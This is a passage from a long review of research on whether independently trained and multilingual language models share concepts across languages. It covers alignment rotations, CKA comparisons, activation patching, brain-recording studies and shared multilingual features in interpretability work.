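where $x_i$ is the vector of an English word and $z_i$ that of its translation. They tried this map on words it had not been fitted to. For 53% of them, the closest Spanish vector belonged to the dictionary's translation, and for 75% the translation was among the closest five. From English to Vietnamese these figures fell to 10% and 30%, partly because the Vietnamese vocabulary contained many synonyms and only an exact match counted.

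Mikolov and colleagues said the match arises because all languages describe the same real world, in which, for example, a cat is smaller than a dog. Their map also made some mistakes. For the Spanish "imperio" ("empire"), it proposed "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny", which are on the right topic but carry a disapproval that "empire" need not.

Later researchers mostly restricted *W* to rotations. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (2017) gives a reason. For two words to be equally similar whichever language one starts from, the map from Spanish back to English must be the transpose of *W*, the map from English to Spanish. A word mapped to Spanish and back should also return to where it started, which requires $W^\top W = I$, so *W* must be a rotation or reflection.

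Distant languages were harder to match. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested a method that looks for a rotation without any known translations, so it relies entirely on the two clouds of vectors having similar shapes. It found the right Spanish word for 82% of English words and the right Finnish word for about 0.1%. A far larger Finnish corpus didn't help. Accuracy for Finnish rose to 28% when the method started from words spelled identically in both languages, so the two spaces did have something in common.

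Two years later, the same three researchers attributed much of the difficulty to a lack of training text in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020). When they cut the Spanish training text to the size of a small Wikipedia, Spanish became as hard to align with English as Quechua. Spanish normally scored 0.291 higher than Basque for alignment with English, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap shrank to 0.129 when they made the two languages comparable in amount of text, topics and word endings. Differences between the languages themselves may explain the remaining gap.

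A single map is only an approximation. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate maps to different neighbourhoods of the vocabulary and found that the maps differed.

*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* moved from word vectors to BERT, an early type of language model that fills in missing words. One of its tests went beyond comparing geometry. The paper trained a grammar analyser on the internal states of an English model, then ran Chinese sentences through a separate Chinese model, rotated the resulting states into the English model's space and passed them to the analyser. This worked reasonably well, though usually not as well as using one bilingual model. Bilingual models' advantage in similarity scores shrank as the languages grew more distant.

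### The Goldfish comparison

Zhou and colleagues have run the most thorough test so far on models that generate text. They used Goldfish, a family of small models that covers 350 languages, with a separate model for each. The models share a transformer design but no vocabulary, parameters or training text. Their developers adjusted the amount of text so that each language supplies about the same amount of information. The main experiments used nine languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese), which make 36 pairs. Each of these nine models has 125 million parameters and learned from about a gigabyte of text.

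Zhou and colleagues gave parallel sentences to both models in a pair and computed CKA between their representations. As a control, they shuffled the sentences on one side, so that each was paired with the translation of a different sentence. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for correctly paired sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. Correctly paired sentences scored higher for every pair of languages and at every layer. The criticism that model width inflates CKA would not explain the gap, since width would inflate the shuffled scores too. Gröger's rescaling, with 0.17 as a rough threshold, would still give a score of about 0.73.

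Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that surface features of the text cannot explain the gap is slightly too strong, because shuffling removes similarities in length, numerals and punctuation as well as the match in meaning. Untrained models given correctly paired sentences are a better control, and in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure*, replacing the non-English model with a random network lowered the score. Surface similarity therefore probably accounts for some of the 0.78, but not most of it.

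When the researchers compared individual words instead of whole sentences, CKA was 0.38, against 0.03 for the shuffled control. The word-level figure is arguably more relevant to a question about concepts, because a sentence's vector blends all its words. Two models can represent a sentence about an election similarly without closely matching in how they represent "candidate" or "fair". The word-level similarity is far above chance but well below 1.

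Agreement increased steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on more than 10 megabytes also had three times as many parameters, so model size accounts for part of the increase. Agreement also held for English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, where correct pairing raised CKA by between 0.39 and 0.58.

Models aligned better when their languages had similar grammar. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, the rank correlation between CKA and syntactic distance (how much two languages differ in sentence structure) was −0.64. That was stronger than the correlation with geographic distance (−0.44), with how poorly the two models predicted text (−0.43) or with distance on the family tree (−0.37). These measures overlap, and Zhou and colleagues don't try to separate their effects. The 36 pairs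 also come from only nine languages, so they amount to fewer than 36 independent observations.

Chinese and Japanese fit the grammatical explanation badly. On one of the test collections, Chinese aligned better with Japanese than with any other language, both word by word and when the researchers averaged each sentence's vectors. The two languages are unrelated and use different word orders, but Japanese has borrowed many words from Chinese, so contact between speakers may matter as well as grammar.

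The training language does affect the resulting model. An English model trained on 1,000 megabytes resembled an English model trained on 100 megabytes much more than it resembled a model of any other language. But the two English models probably shared some training text, which would exaggerate the difference.

Models from one family might also agree because they share a design. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different projects: Pythia for English, Zh-Pythia for Chinese, Tucano for Portuguese, Bielik for Polish and Minerva for Italian. CKA averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

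This replication is weaker than it looks, partly because Pythia and Zh-Pythia have the same architecture. Minerva's developers describe it as an Italian–English model, with English making up about half of its training text, and Bielik appears to be adapted from Alibaba's multilingual Qwen2.5, whose architecture it shares. Without Minerva and Bielik, three pairs remain, with scores of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.84. These are still far above their shuffled scores, so the result holds, but fewer pairs support it.

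### One rotation for a whole language

For each pair of Goldfish models, Zhou and colleagues used four-fifths of about 5,000 parallel sentences to find the Procrustes rotation that best aligned the two models' vectors, and kept the rest for testing. After rotation, a test sentence's vector was closer to its translation's than to any other of roughly a thousand candidates 88.7% of the time. Without rotation, this happened 0.2% of the time.

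Zhou and colleagues also tried an unrestricted linear map and a small neural network. Both came closer to the target vectors on average but found the right translation only about 81% of the time. They suggest that these maps stretch some directions more than others, which reduces the average error but changes the angles the search depends on. If so, the angles between sentences in one language are already close to those in the other, and a more flexible map distorts them. The rotation did even better in the middle layers, where it found about 98% of the French, Russian and Chinese translations of English sentences and 92% of the Arabic ones.

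Despite these high figures, the rotated vectors matched their targets poorly. At layer 8 of 12, the error left after rotation was between 79% and 93% as large as the target vectors themselves. A search can still succeed because the right translation only has to be closer than the other candidates, most of which are about something else. The error is spread thinly over many directions, and about nine-tenths of it lies outside the ten directions along which the target sentences vary most.

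Zhou and colleagues argue that an error of this kind may have little practical effect, because it lies in directions the model hardly uses. They may be right, but the model may still use a direction heavily even if sentences vary little along it. A fine distinction, such as the one between keeping something private and keeping it secret, makes little difference to most sentences, so it could easily lie in one of the minor directions that the rotation gets wrong.

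### Moving France into a German model

The patching experiment tests whether one model can use another's state. Suppose the English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads "Die Hauptstadt von Deutschland ist", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the English model and save its vector for "France" at every layer.
2. Multiply each saved vector by the rotation for that layer. The rotations come from the parallel sentences, without any further fitting.
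3. Run the German model, but from some layer *j* up to the last layer replace its vector for "Deutschland" with the rotated English one.
4. Check whether "Paris" has become more probable as the next word.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$h^{(k)}_{\text{Deutschland}} \leftarrow W^{(k)}\, h^{(k)}_{\text{France}} \qquad \text{for } k = j, \ldots, 12$$

The replacement happens at the country's name, so the German model has to use its own computations to carry the inserted information to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the answer.

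The 30 countries form 870 ordered pairs of different countries. The English state made its own answer more probable in 66% to 85% of these pairs, depending on whether the receiving model was French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. To estimate a ceiling, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a state from the receiving model itself (so the German model received its own vector for "Frankreich"), which succeeded in 76% to 98% of cases. Random vectors with the same statistical profile as the English states succeeded about half the time, and English states without the rotation did worse than the random vectors.

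A patch counts as a success if it pushes the model's prediction in the right direction, even if the answer doesn't change. For example, a patch that lowered the German model's probability for "Berlin" from 60% to 50% and raised "Paris" from 1% to 3% would count, although the model would still answer "Berlin". Zhou and colleagues sometimes write that the patch flips the prediction, but their measure doesn't show that. They also chose the starting layer *j* separately for each language to get the best results. With *j* fixed at 2, the German figure fell from 85% to about 80%.

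They repeated the English-to-German test, with *j* fixed, on six more kinds of fact. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the transplanted state made its own answer more likely.

| Kind of fact | Pairs | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City → country | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Landmark → city | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
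| Country → continent | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Work → author | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Work → composer | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Invention → inventor | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

A random state succeeded in only 5% of the continent pairs, so 50% is not the right baseline for every row. Compared with 5%, 53% is one of the stronger results. In the two smallest sets, the English state did better than the supposed ceiling, probably because of noise.

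*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, a 2026 study of the same Goldfish models, reports that states moved between models without a rotation still steered the receiving model's predictions in meaningful directions, most strongly in the early and middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the below-chance results that Zhou and colleagues obtained without a rotation, and with their 0.2% retrieval rate. Independently trained models would not be expected to use the same coordinates, unless perhaps they started from the same random weights. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiments with a rotation are the safer evidence.

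Neither study identifies which concepts the models share. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes a way to find out. Zhou and Salhan would train a sparse autoencoder on each Goldfish model to break its states into separate features, record how strongly each feature responds to translations of the same sentences, and match every feature in one language with its best counterpart in another. Features with counterparts in, say, 90% of the languages would count as universal. The paper is a research plan and reports no results. They expect to find features for punctuation, numerals and other very general patterns, which would not reveal much about concepts such as fairness.

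### The same story in three languages

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used recordings of brain activity from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They also gave the text to three separate BERT models, one for each language.

They first compared the models with each other by fitting a rotation from one model's vectors to another's on half of the story's 1,649 sentences. They then measured how well the rotated vectors correlated with the other model's vectors on the remaining half, and subtracted the score of untrained models. The resulting correlation rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last. These numbers are small and not comparable with CKA scores. But untrained models would also pick up sentence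 length and similar cues, so subtracting their score removes the surface resemblance that shuffling could not rule out.

Zada and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts activity at each point in an English listener's brain from the English BERT's vectors. They used it to predict activity during a part of the story it had not been fitted to, and compared the predictions with the brain activity of French and Chinese listeners who heard the same part in their own languages. The model predicted activity well in almost exactly the same brain regions across languages as within a language (the two maps correlated at 0.974). Accuracy was slightly lower across languages, most clearly in areas that process the sounds of speech.

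This is good evidence that a model trained only on English captures something about the story that French and Chinese listeners also take from it. It is unclear how fine-grained this shared understanding is, because brain scans are slow and noisy, and the comparison across languages averaged activity over whole sentences. Listeners might share a response to the fox's sad farewell but differ over what the fox means by being "tamed". Zada and colleagues also note that they used a single children's book, whose professional translators were trying to preserve its meaning.

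### What could have made the models agree

Some of the agreement might come from training text for one language containing text in another. To check this, Zhou and colleagues ran a language identification program on 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus. In the eight main languages other than English, at most 0.1% of lines were in English. That is about one megabyte out of a thousand, less text than the smallest models in the study were trained on, so it could hardly account for a CKA of 0.78.

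The same reasoning is less reassuring for the low-resource languages. English made up 1.54% of the Swahili lines, which would be about 15 megabytes, or three times as much text as the smallest models were trained on. The Tagalog and Amharic data would contain roughly 8 and 6 megabytes of English. This English text may therefore explain part of these languages' alignment with English.

If leakage is not the main cause in the nine main languages, separate models could still come to agree for several other reasons. Mikolov and Zhou favour the explanation that people write about the same world. Capitals, cats and winters are the same whatever language people write in, so the words for them appear in similar contexts in every language.

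Different communities also share many social structures, needs and goals, so most of them arrive at some concept of a parent, as Zada and colleagues point out. Unlike the first explanation, this one covers concepts that correspond to nothing in the physical world, such as promises and insults. People in every society have to rely on each other and can be humiliated, and they write about it.

A Chinese corpus also contains translated novels and manuals, as well as agency news and encyclopaedia articles adapted from English. A program that identifies languages counts all of this as Chinese, so an audit like Zhou's cannot detect it. A model trained only on Chinese may therefore have learned some of its concepts indirectly from English-speaking writers.

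Søgaard and colleagues' experiments show that two sets of word vectors can have different shapes when their source texts cover different parts of the same world. When the English and Spanish texts came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, the accuracy of matching words without a dictionary fell to nearly zero. Using identically spelled words as starting points often restored reasonable accuracy, so some common structure remained. The agreement between Goldfish models may likewise depend on people writing about similar topics online in all nine languages.

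The effect of grammatical distance doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Speakers of closely related languages often live near each other, share institutions and translate each other's books, so English should align better with German than Hindi does with Chinese under any of the explanations. A better test would remove translations from the training text, or train the models on different topics, and measure how much agreement remains. Zada and colleagues' English and French models come a little closer to this, since the French one learned from digitised historical newspapers and the English one from Wikipedia and books. Translated web pages therefore cannot explain much of their agreement, although older translations might.

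The reason models agree matters for value concepts. An English and a Chinese model might agree about privacy because people everywhere need some control over what others know about them, in which case the agreement reflects something the two populations share. But if the models agree because the Chinese corpus contains many translated privacy policies, their agreement reflects the influence of English-language law and business, and may misrepresent how most Chinese speakers use the word.

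### What parallel sentences leave out

All the main experiments on whole sentences rely on translated text, which biases them towards finding agreement because translation hides differences in how languages divide things up. "The minister resigned on Tuesday" can be translated into all nine Goldfish languages with almost no change in meaning. But when a word has no close equivalent, the translator uses a phrase, an approximation or a borrowed term instead, and the experiment then compares the original word with that substitute.

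A high score therefore shows that models represent content similarly when it translates well, but not how much of either language translates well. Suppose two languages share 80 of their 100 concepts, and every test sentence uses only those 80. Models trained on each language could then score perfectly and still differ on a fifth of their concepts.

The wrong answers in the retrieval test are also easy to rule out, because the translation of a sentence about a volcano competes with sentences about elections and football. Testing whether the models distinguish similar concepts in the same way would require wrong answers that differ only slightly in meaning, such as versions of one sentence that call an act "private", "secret" or "hidden". A score of 88.7% against unrelated sentences gives little indication of how well the rotation would do on these.

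The patching tests have a similar bias, because every question in them has one correct factual answer. Speakers of different languages agree, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. The models are also small. Zhou and colleagues stopped at about a billion parameters because most larger models that their makers call monolingual contain measurable amounts of other languages. They expect alignment to keep growing with scale, as it did up to that point, but larger models might equally become better at learning what is specific to their own language.

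### Value concepts in monolingual models

Nobody appears to have tested whether separate monolingual models share value concepts, as Zhou and colleagues did for capitals and countries. The closest work measures moral ratings. *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022) reported first experiments on monolingual and multilingual models with a method called MoralDirection, which looks for a line in a model's representation space that runs from bad actions to good ones and scores each action by its position along that line.

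Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, extended this to Arabic, Czech, German, Chinese and English and compared monolingual models with a multilingual one. They found that multilingual models encoded different moral leanings in different languages, but that these did not necessarily match differences of opinion between people in the countries concerned. A difference between two models' moral scores is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two cultures. It could also come from scarce training data or from how a particular model was trained.

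Moral scores don't settle whether the models share the same concepts. An English and an Arabic model might both rate "humiliating a guest" as very bad but differ on which remarks humiliate a guest. A direct test could fit a rotation between the two models on everyday sentences, use it to carry the English model's direction for "humiliating" into the Arabic model, and measure how well that direction sorts borderline remarks that Arabic speakers have judged. If it sorted them as well as the Arabic model's own direction does, the two models would share the concept in a sense that matters for writing down values. If it got the obvious insults right but the borderline remarks wrong, the models would differ in a way that matters for a value specification, despite their high alignment scores.

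## Does one multilingual model use the same concepts for all its languages?

People who prompt an AI system in Arabic or Chinese are nearly always using a multilingual model, so most of the sharing of concepts that affects them happens inside a single network. In the usual account, the network's early layers turn the words of a particular language into concepts, its middle layers work with features that are largely the same for every language, and its late layers turn the result back into words. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared middle a semantic hub, after a theory that the human brain has a central region that combines knowledge from sight, hearing and the other senses.

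### The opposite of "small"

In a 2025 study published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced these stages in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its internal states into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and worked out which features drove which others.

In the French version, some early features combine the fragments of "contraire" ("opposite"), while others represent the smallness of "petit". In the middle layers, features for opposites become active at the end of the prompt and help to activate features that promote words for "large". Separate features represent the language of the text as French. The late layers combine "large" with "French", and the model answers "grand". The Chinese prompt starts from "小" and ends with "大", but the middle-layer processing is much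 the same. Of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only ten had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three, so a feature can be active in every language but matter more in some than in others.

The researchers then replaced one part of the process at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

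These swaps are good evidence that the model uses the shared features, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in an ordinary prompt, and the method cannot trace the part of the route from "opposite" to "large" that runs through attention, the mechanism by which one token's vector draws on others.

To see how far the example generalises, the researchers recorded which features were active as the models processed paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. Overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes this as shared circuitry that increases with scale.

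### Reading and steering the middle layers

Earlier evidence for the three stages came from a simpler method, the logit lens. It takes the step that normally turns the final vector into next-token probabilities, using a matrix *O*, and applies it to the vector $h^{(j)}$ from an earlier layer *j*:

$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(O\,h^{(j)}\big)$$

Researchers can decode a model's middle layers to see which word it would produce if it stopped there. Wendler and colleagues tried this in 2024 on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English. According to Wu and colleagues, when the model did simple tasks in other languages, such as translating or repeating single words, its middle layers were closer to the English word than to the word it finally produced.

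Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary text. When Llama 3 processed Chinese Wikipedia sentences, its states were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself from layer 17 until almost the last layer. After the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", for example, they would expect the state to be closer to "write" than to "写". In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle-layer states tended to be closer to Chinese words even when the input was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, had no clear intermediate language, and the tokens nearest its intermediate states were mostly meaningless symbols. Yet in all four models they tested, including BLOOM, English and Chinese versions of a sentence had more similar vectors in the middle layers than unrelated sentences did. A model's middle layers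 can evidently represent a sentence similarly across languages even when those representations can't be read as words in any one language.

They also tried to change the tone of Spanish and Chinese text by adding the difference between the model's states for "Good" and "Bad" in English. They call this consistently successful, but in Llama 3 every change was smaller than the spread between repeated runs, and trying to make Chinese text more positive raised its score only from 0.178 to 0.179. Their work on images is more convincing. They replaced a model's representation of a coloured patch with a vector made from English colour words, then asked the model which colours were in the image. At the best layers, it named the new colour and still correctly named the untouched colour beside it more than 80% of the time.

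### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 two prompts, one to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the model's state at the end of the first prompt into the end of the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at any layer up to 11 of 31, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and after that "libro", the Italian for "book". The model apparently determined the output language before the concept, so for a few layers the researchers could change the language alone.

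It might still have had one concept of a book for German and another for Chinese. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept across several languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell}$, the average over *k* languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Researchers averaged a model's internal states for words with the same meaning in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt. The model produced the right Chinese word with even higher probability than when they inserted a state from one language. This suggests that averaging preserves the concept while blending the language-specific parts, since the model could not have translated the average if concept and language were inseparable.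 The same improvement appeared in several other models, including one ten times larger.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment with 398 nouns and checked many of the answers by hand. They found that some of the apparent improvement was a change of word sense. The French "avocat" means both a lawyer and an avocado. The model could translate it as "avocado" without the intervention, but produced "attorney" after receiving a state averaged over other languages, most of which have separate words for the two.

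Averaging therefore keeps the meaning the languages share and discards what is specific to one of them. If the French and Chinese words for privacy covered slightly different cases, averaging would remove that difference too, so the experiment supports a shared core of meaning but doesn't settle exactly which cases a concept covers. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple concepts, not language-specific ones such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

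### Shared grammar

The evidence covers grammar as well as concrete objects. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained a simple classifier to detect each grammatical property, such as plural number or past tense, in each language that marks it. For each classifier, they listed the 32 autoencoder features that influenced it most, then compared the lists across languages.

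Up to half of the features on these lists were shared. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, the accuracy of the classifiers for Llama fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered accuracy to 67%, so a small set of features accounts for most of the drop.

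This test shows what the researchers' classifiers rely on, which may not be what the model relies on. So Brinkmann and colleagues also used the features to alter the model's translations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the circuits behind two grammatical tasks in English and Chinese, and also found evidence that the two languages share them.

### Is the shared space English?

Researchers disagree about why English words appear in the middle layers. Some think the model in effect translates its input into English and works in English, while others think the middle layers are neutral between languages and the English words are a by-product of the method. The Claude study takes a position in between, concluding that the features are multilingual but that English is the default output. The features for "large" push directly towards the English word, whereas other languages depend more on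 extra features that call for a word in that language.

The logit lens cannot distinguish between these views, because it measures which word a state would most easily produce. A language-neutral concept would look English if the model could most easily turn it into an English word. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with a method that ignores output words. They recorded the model's states for text in each language, fitted a statistical distribution to each set, and checked which distribution a new state matched best. For Llama 3.1, the logit lens still pointed strongly to English in layers where the second method already favoured the language of the task. The two methods agreed more closely for Apertus, the most multilingual model they tested, where neither found much English. They conclude that each method captures a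 different aspect of the model's processing and that neither reveals a single internal language.

Interventions are more informative. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, collected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, then repeated the test with a state from an unrelated sentence. In a 34-layer Gemma model, either state switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16. The state from the unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the signal that caused the switch carried a choice of language and no content.

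Content appeared one layer later, at layer 17. In a reading test, a state from the matching question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while a state from a different question left it near the 25% expected from guessing. The model chose between languages other than English only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model. Dumas and colleagues had earlier found that models choose the language before the concept. Qian and Scherrer's result refines that finding, since the early choice may be a default to English that the model later overrides.

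If the shared concepts were English, English states should also make the best patches. Körner and colleagues tested this in EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European languages, with a third to a half of its training text in English. When the output was Russian or Chinese, states averaged over languages other than English worked at least as well as English states. This counts against the view that the model works in English, though the comparison slightly disadvantaged English, because averaging over many language pairs removes noise and the English states came from a single copying task.

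A more direct test would use distinctions that English lacks. French and Spanish have separate verbs for knowing a fact ("savoir", "saber") and knowing a person ("connaître", "conocer"), while English uses "know" for both. When translating single verbs from French to Spanish, a model that goes through English words should mix these up, while one that goes through language-neutral concepts should keep them apart. Researchers could also remove the part of a model's internal state that marks it as English and check whether translation between two other languages gets worse.

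Changing the training text would also help, because Baichuan-2 and Llama differ in more than their main language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) does this by retraining models on different proportions of English. It also reports that changing a small set of features in the final layers changes the output language.

The view in the Claude study seems the most plausible on present evidence. The concepts shared across languages do not seem to be English words, but models convert them into English more readily than into other languages, at least when the models learned mostly from English.

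Some systems openly work in English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) finds that agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, often translate a request into English and plan in English before answering. Removing the translation tool made three of the four models less consistent across languages, in a comparison that controlled for length. Two models told to reason in the language of the task did so less than 1% of the time. In such systems, the wording of the English translation affects everything that follows, however neutral the middle layers are.

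### How sharing develops during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed BLOOM through its training. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they looked for the neurons (single entries in a layer's internal vectors) whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. They did this separately for each language. By the end of training, about a sixth of the top 500 neurons for a concept were the same in any two languages, with the most overlap in the middle layers. Over the same period, it became harder to tell from the early and middle layers which language the input was in.

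Riemenschneider and Frank used only Spanish sentences to find the model's neurons for "earthquake", then activated those neurons and let the model write freely. After 10,000 training steps it mostly wrote in Spanish, but after 400,000 it usually wrote about earthquakes in English. Apparently, the neurons had come to represent the concept independently of language, and the model defaulted to a language it had learned well. Activating neurons found with Swahili sentences never produced Swahili text.

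They attribute the change to compression. A model with limited capacity saves space by storing "house", "casa" and "Haus" once instead of three times. This fits the timing, but they didn't vary capacity while holding everything else constant, so other explanations remain possible.

Körner and colleagues found no such language-specific phase in EuroLLM. They repeated the patching experiment at 26 points during training, and averaged concepts already worked early on. The two studies may not conflict, because a short language-specific phase could have ended before the first of those points. EuroLLM learned from about four trillion tokens, so the points were roughly 150 billion tokens apart if they were evenly spaced. The studies also measured different things, and a model can have a usable shared concept before individual neurons line up.

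EuroLLM's training text also included translated sentences, which directly teach a model that two expressions mean the same thing. In the last tenth of training, its developers replaced translations to and from English with translations among many languages, and the model got better at translating Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian words. Körner and colleagues suspect that the new translations caused this. But the share of high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, rose from 9% to about 34% at the same time, which could also explain the improvement.

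Sharing was weaker for uncommon words. With patched states, the model translated frequent nouns correctly early in training but got some rare ones wrong for almost all of it. Its mistakes were usually close in meaning, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". The model may therefore place a rare concept in the right region of the shared space without distinguishing it from its neighbours.

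### When shared features are not interchangeable

If a feature really does the same job in two languages, its value in one should be able to replace its value in the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in five small models. Each model solved school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the researchers kept only the problems that it solved in all six languages. A sparse autoencoder then described each internal state using 128 active features. For every feature that was active in both of two languages, they replaced its value in one with its value in the other and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

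$$\text{disruption per feature} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cross}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{same}}}{|S|}$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, in this case the model's predictions before and after the swap. The formula takes the divergence caused by a swap between languages, subtracts the divergence caused by a swap within one language, and divides the result by the number of swapped features, |*S*|. If swapping 64 shared features causes a divergence of 0.70 between languages and 0.06 within one, the disruption is (0.70 − 0.06)/64, or 0.01 per feature.

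Bogdanov and Huang built a second autoencoder, the geometry-invariant sparse autoencoder (GI-SAE), which is trained to describe the same problem with similar features in every language. This made the languages more similar at nearly every layer, as measured by CKA, but made the shared features more interchangeable in only some models.

| Model | Active features shared between languages, ordinary autoencoder | Layers where GI-SAE reduced disruption per feature |
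|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |

Llama had the largest gain in CKA, up to 0.67, but this brought little improvement at most layers. Training an autoencoder to give similar descriptions across languages doesn't change the model it describes, so it cannot make the model treat those languages alike. Gemma's result is more troubling because its features overlapped heavily without such training, yet swapping the values of shared features still changed the most likely next token between 18% and 63% of the time, depending on the layer. Some of that disruption comes from changing more than a hundred features at once, but it also suggests that two languages can use the same feature at different strengths and that later layers respond to the strength.

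These results make it less likely that the three-stage picture holds for multilingual models in general. Models of similar size differed greatly in how much they shared across languages, and in four of the five, similarity between languages peaked near the last layers instead of in the middle. The task may explain the late peak. Bogdanov and Huang took their measurements close to the final answer, which is a number in every language, so the models had little to convert back into French or Chinese. The most consistently shared features responded to things like the punctuation before an answer, which are less interesting than shared mathematical ideas.

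The low figures for Llama and Phi may also understate how much those models share across languages. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, and the researchers matched positions by counting back from the end, so they may often have compared different steps of the reasoning. Brinkmann and colleagues found much more overlap in a larger Llama model when they looked for specific grammatical properties. All five models have at most four billion parameters, and the Claude study suggests that larger models share more.

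Still, most evidence for shared middle layers does not meet the standard set by the swap experiments. A feature for cruelty might be active in both English and Swahili but weaker in Swahili. A count of shared features would miss that difference, and the concept's boundary could shift as it did with the lower harmfulness scores in the Khmer example.

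## Do models inherit the different ways languages divide up the world?

Linguistic relativity is the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. It is also called the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Whorf wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages". He was thinking more of grammar than of vocabulary. If he was right about people, a model that learns from their writing might pick up the same divisions.

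The strong form of the idea holds that language determines thought, so that speakers of some languages cannot think certain things. The weak form holds only that language influences thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* explains that critics tend to find the strong form implausible and the weak form trivial. People often think about things that nobody has named yet, which counts against the strong form, and nobody doubts that language has some influence. The weak form becomes interesting when it predicts a measurable difference in thought or behavior between speakers whose language forces them to make a distinction and speakers whose language leaves it optional.

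Greek, for example, has separate words for light blue and dark blue and no word that covers both. Greek speakers react faster when they sort light and dark blue chips, but English speakers can see the difference too. Tamil speakers have to choose between a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that doesn't.

The psychologist Dan Slobin proposed a more limited effect that he called thinking for speaking. On his account, a Spanish speaker considers how formal a relationship is while choosing between the formal and informal words for "you", and the effect fades once she stops preparing to speak. One study supports him, finding that the influence of grammatical gender on how bilinguals represented objects depended on which language they were using.

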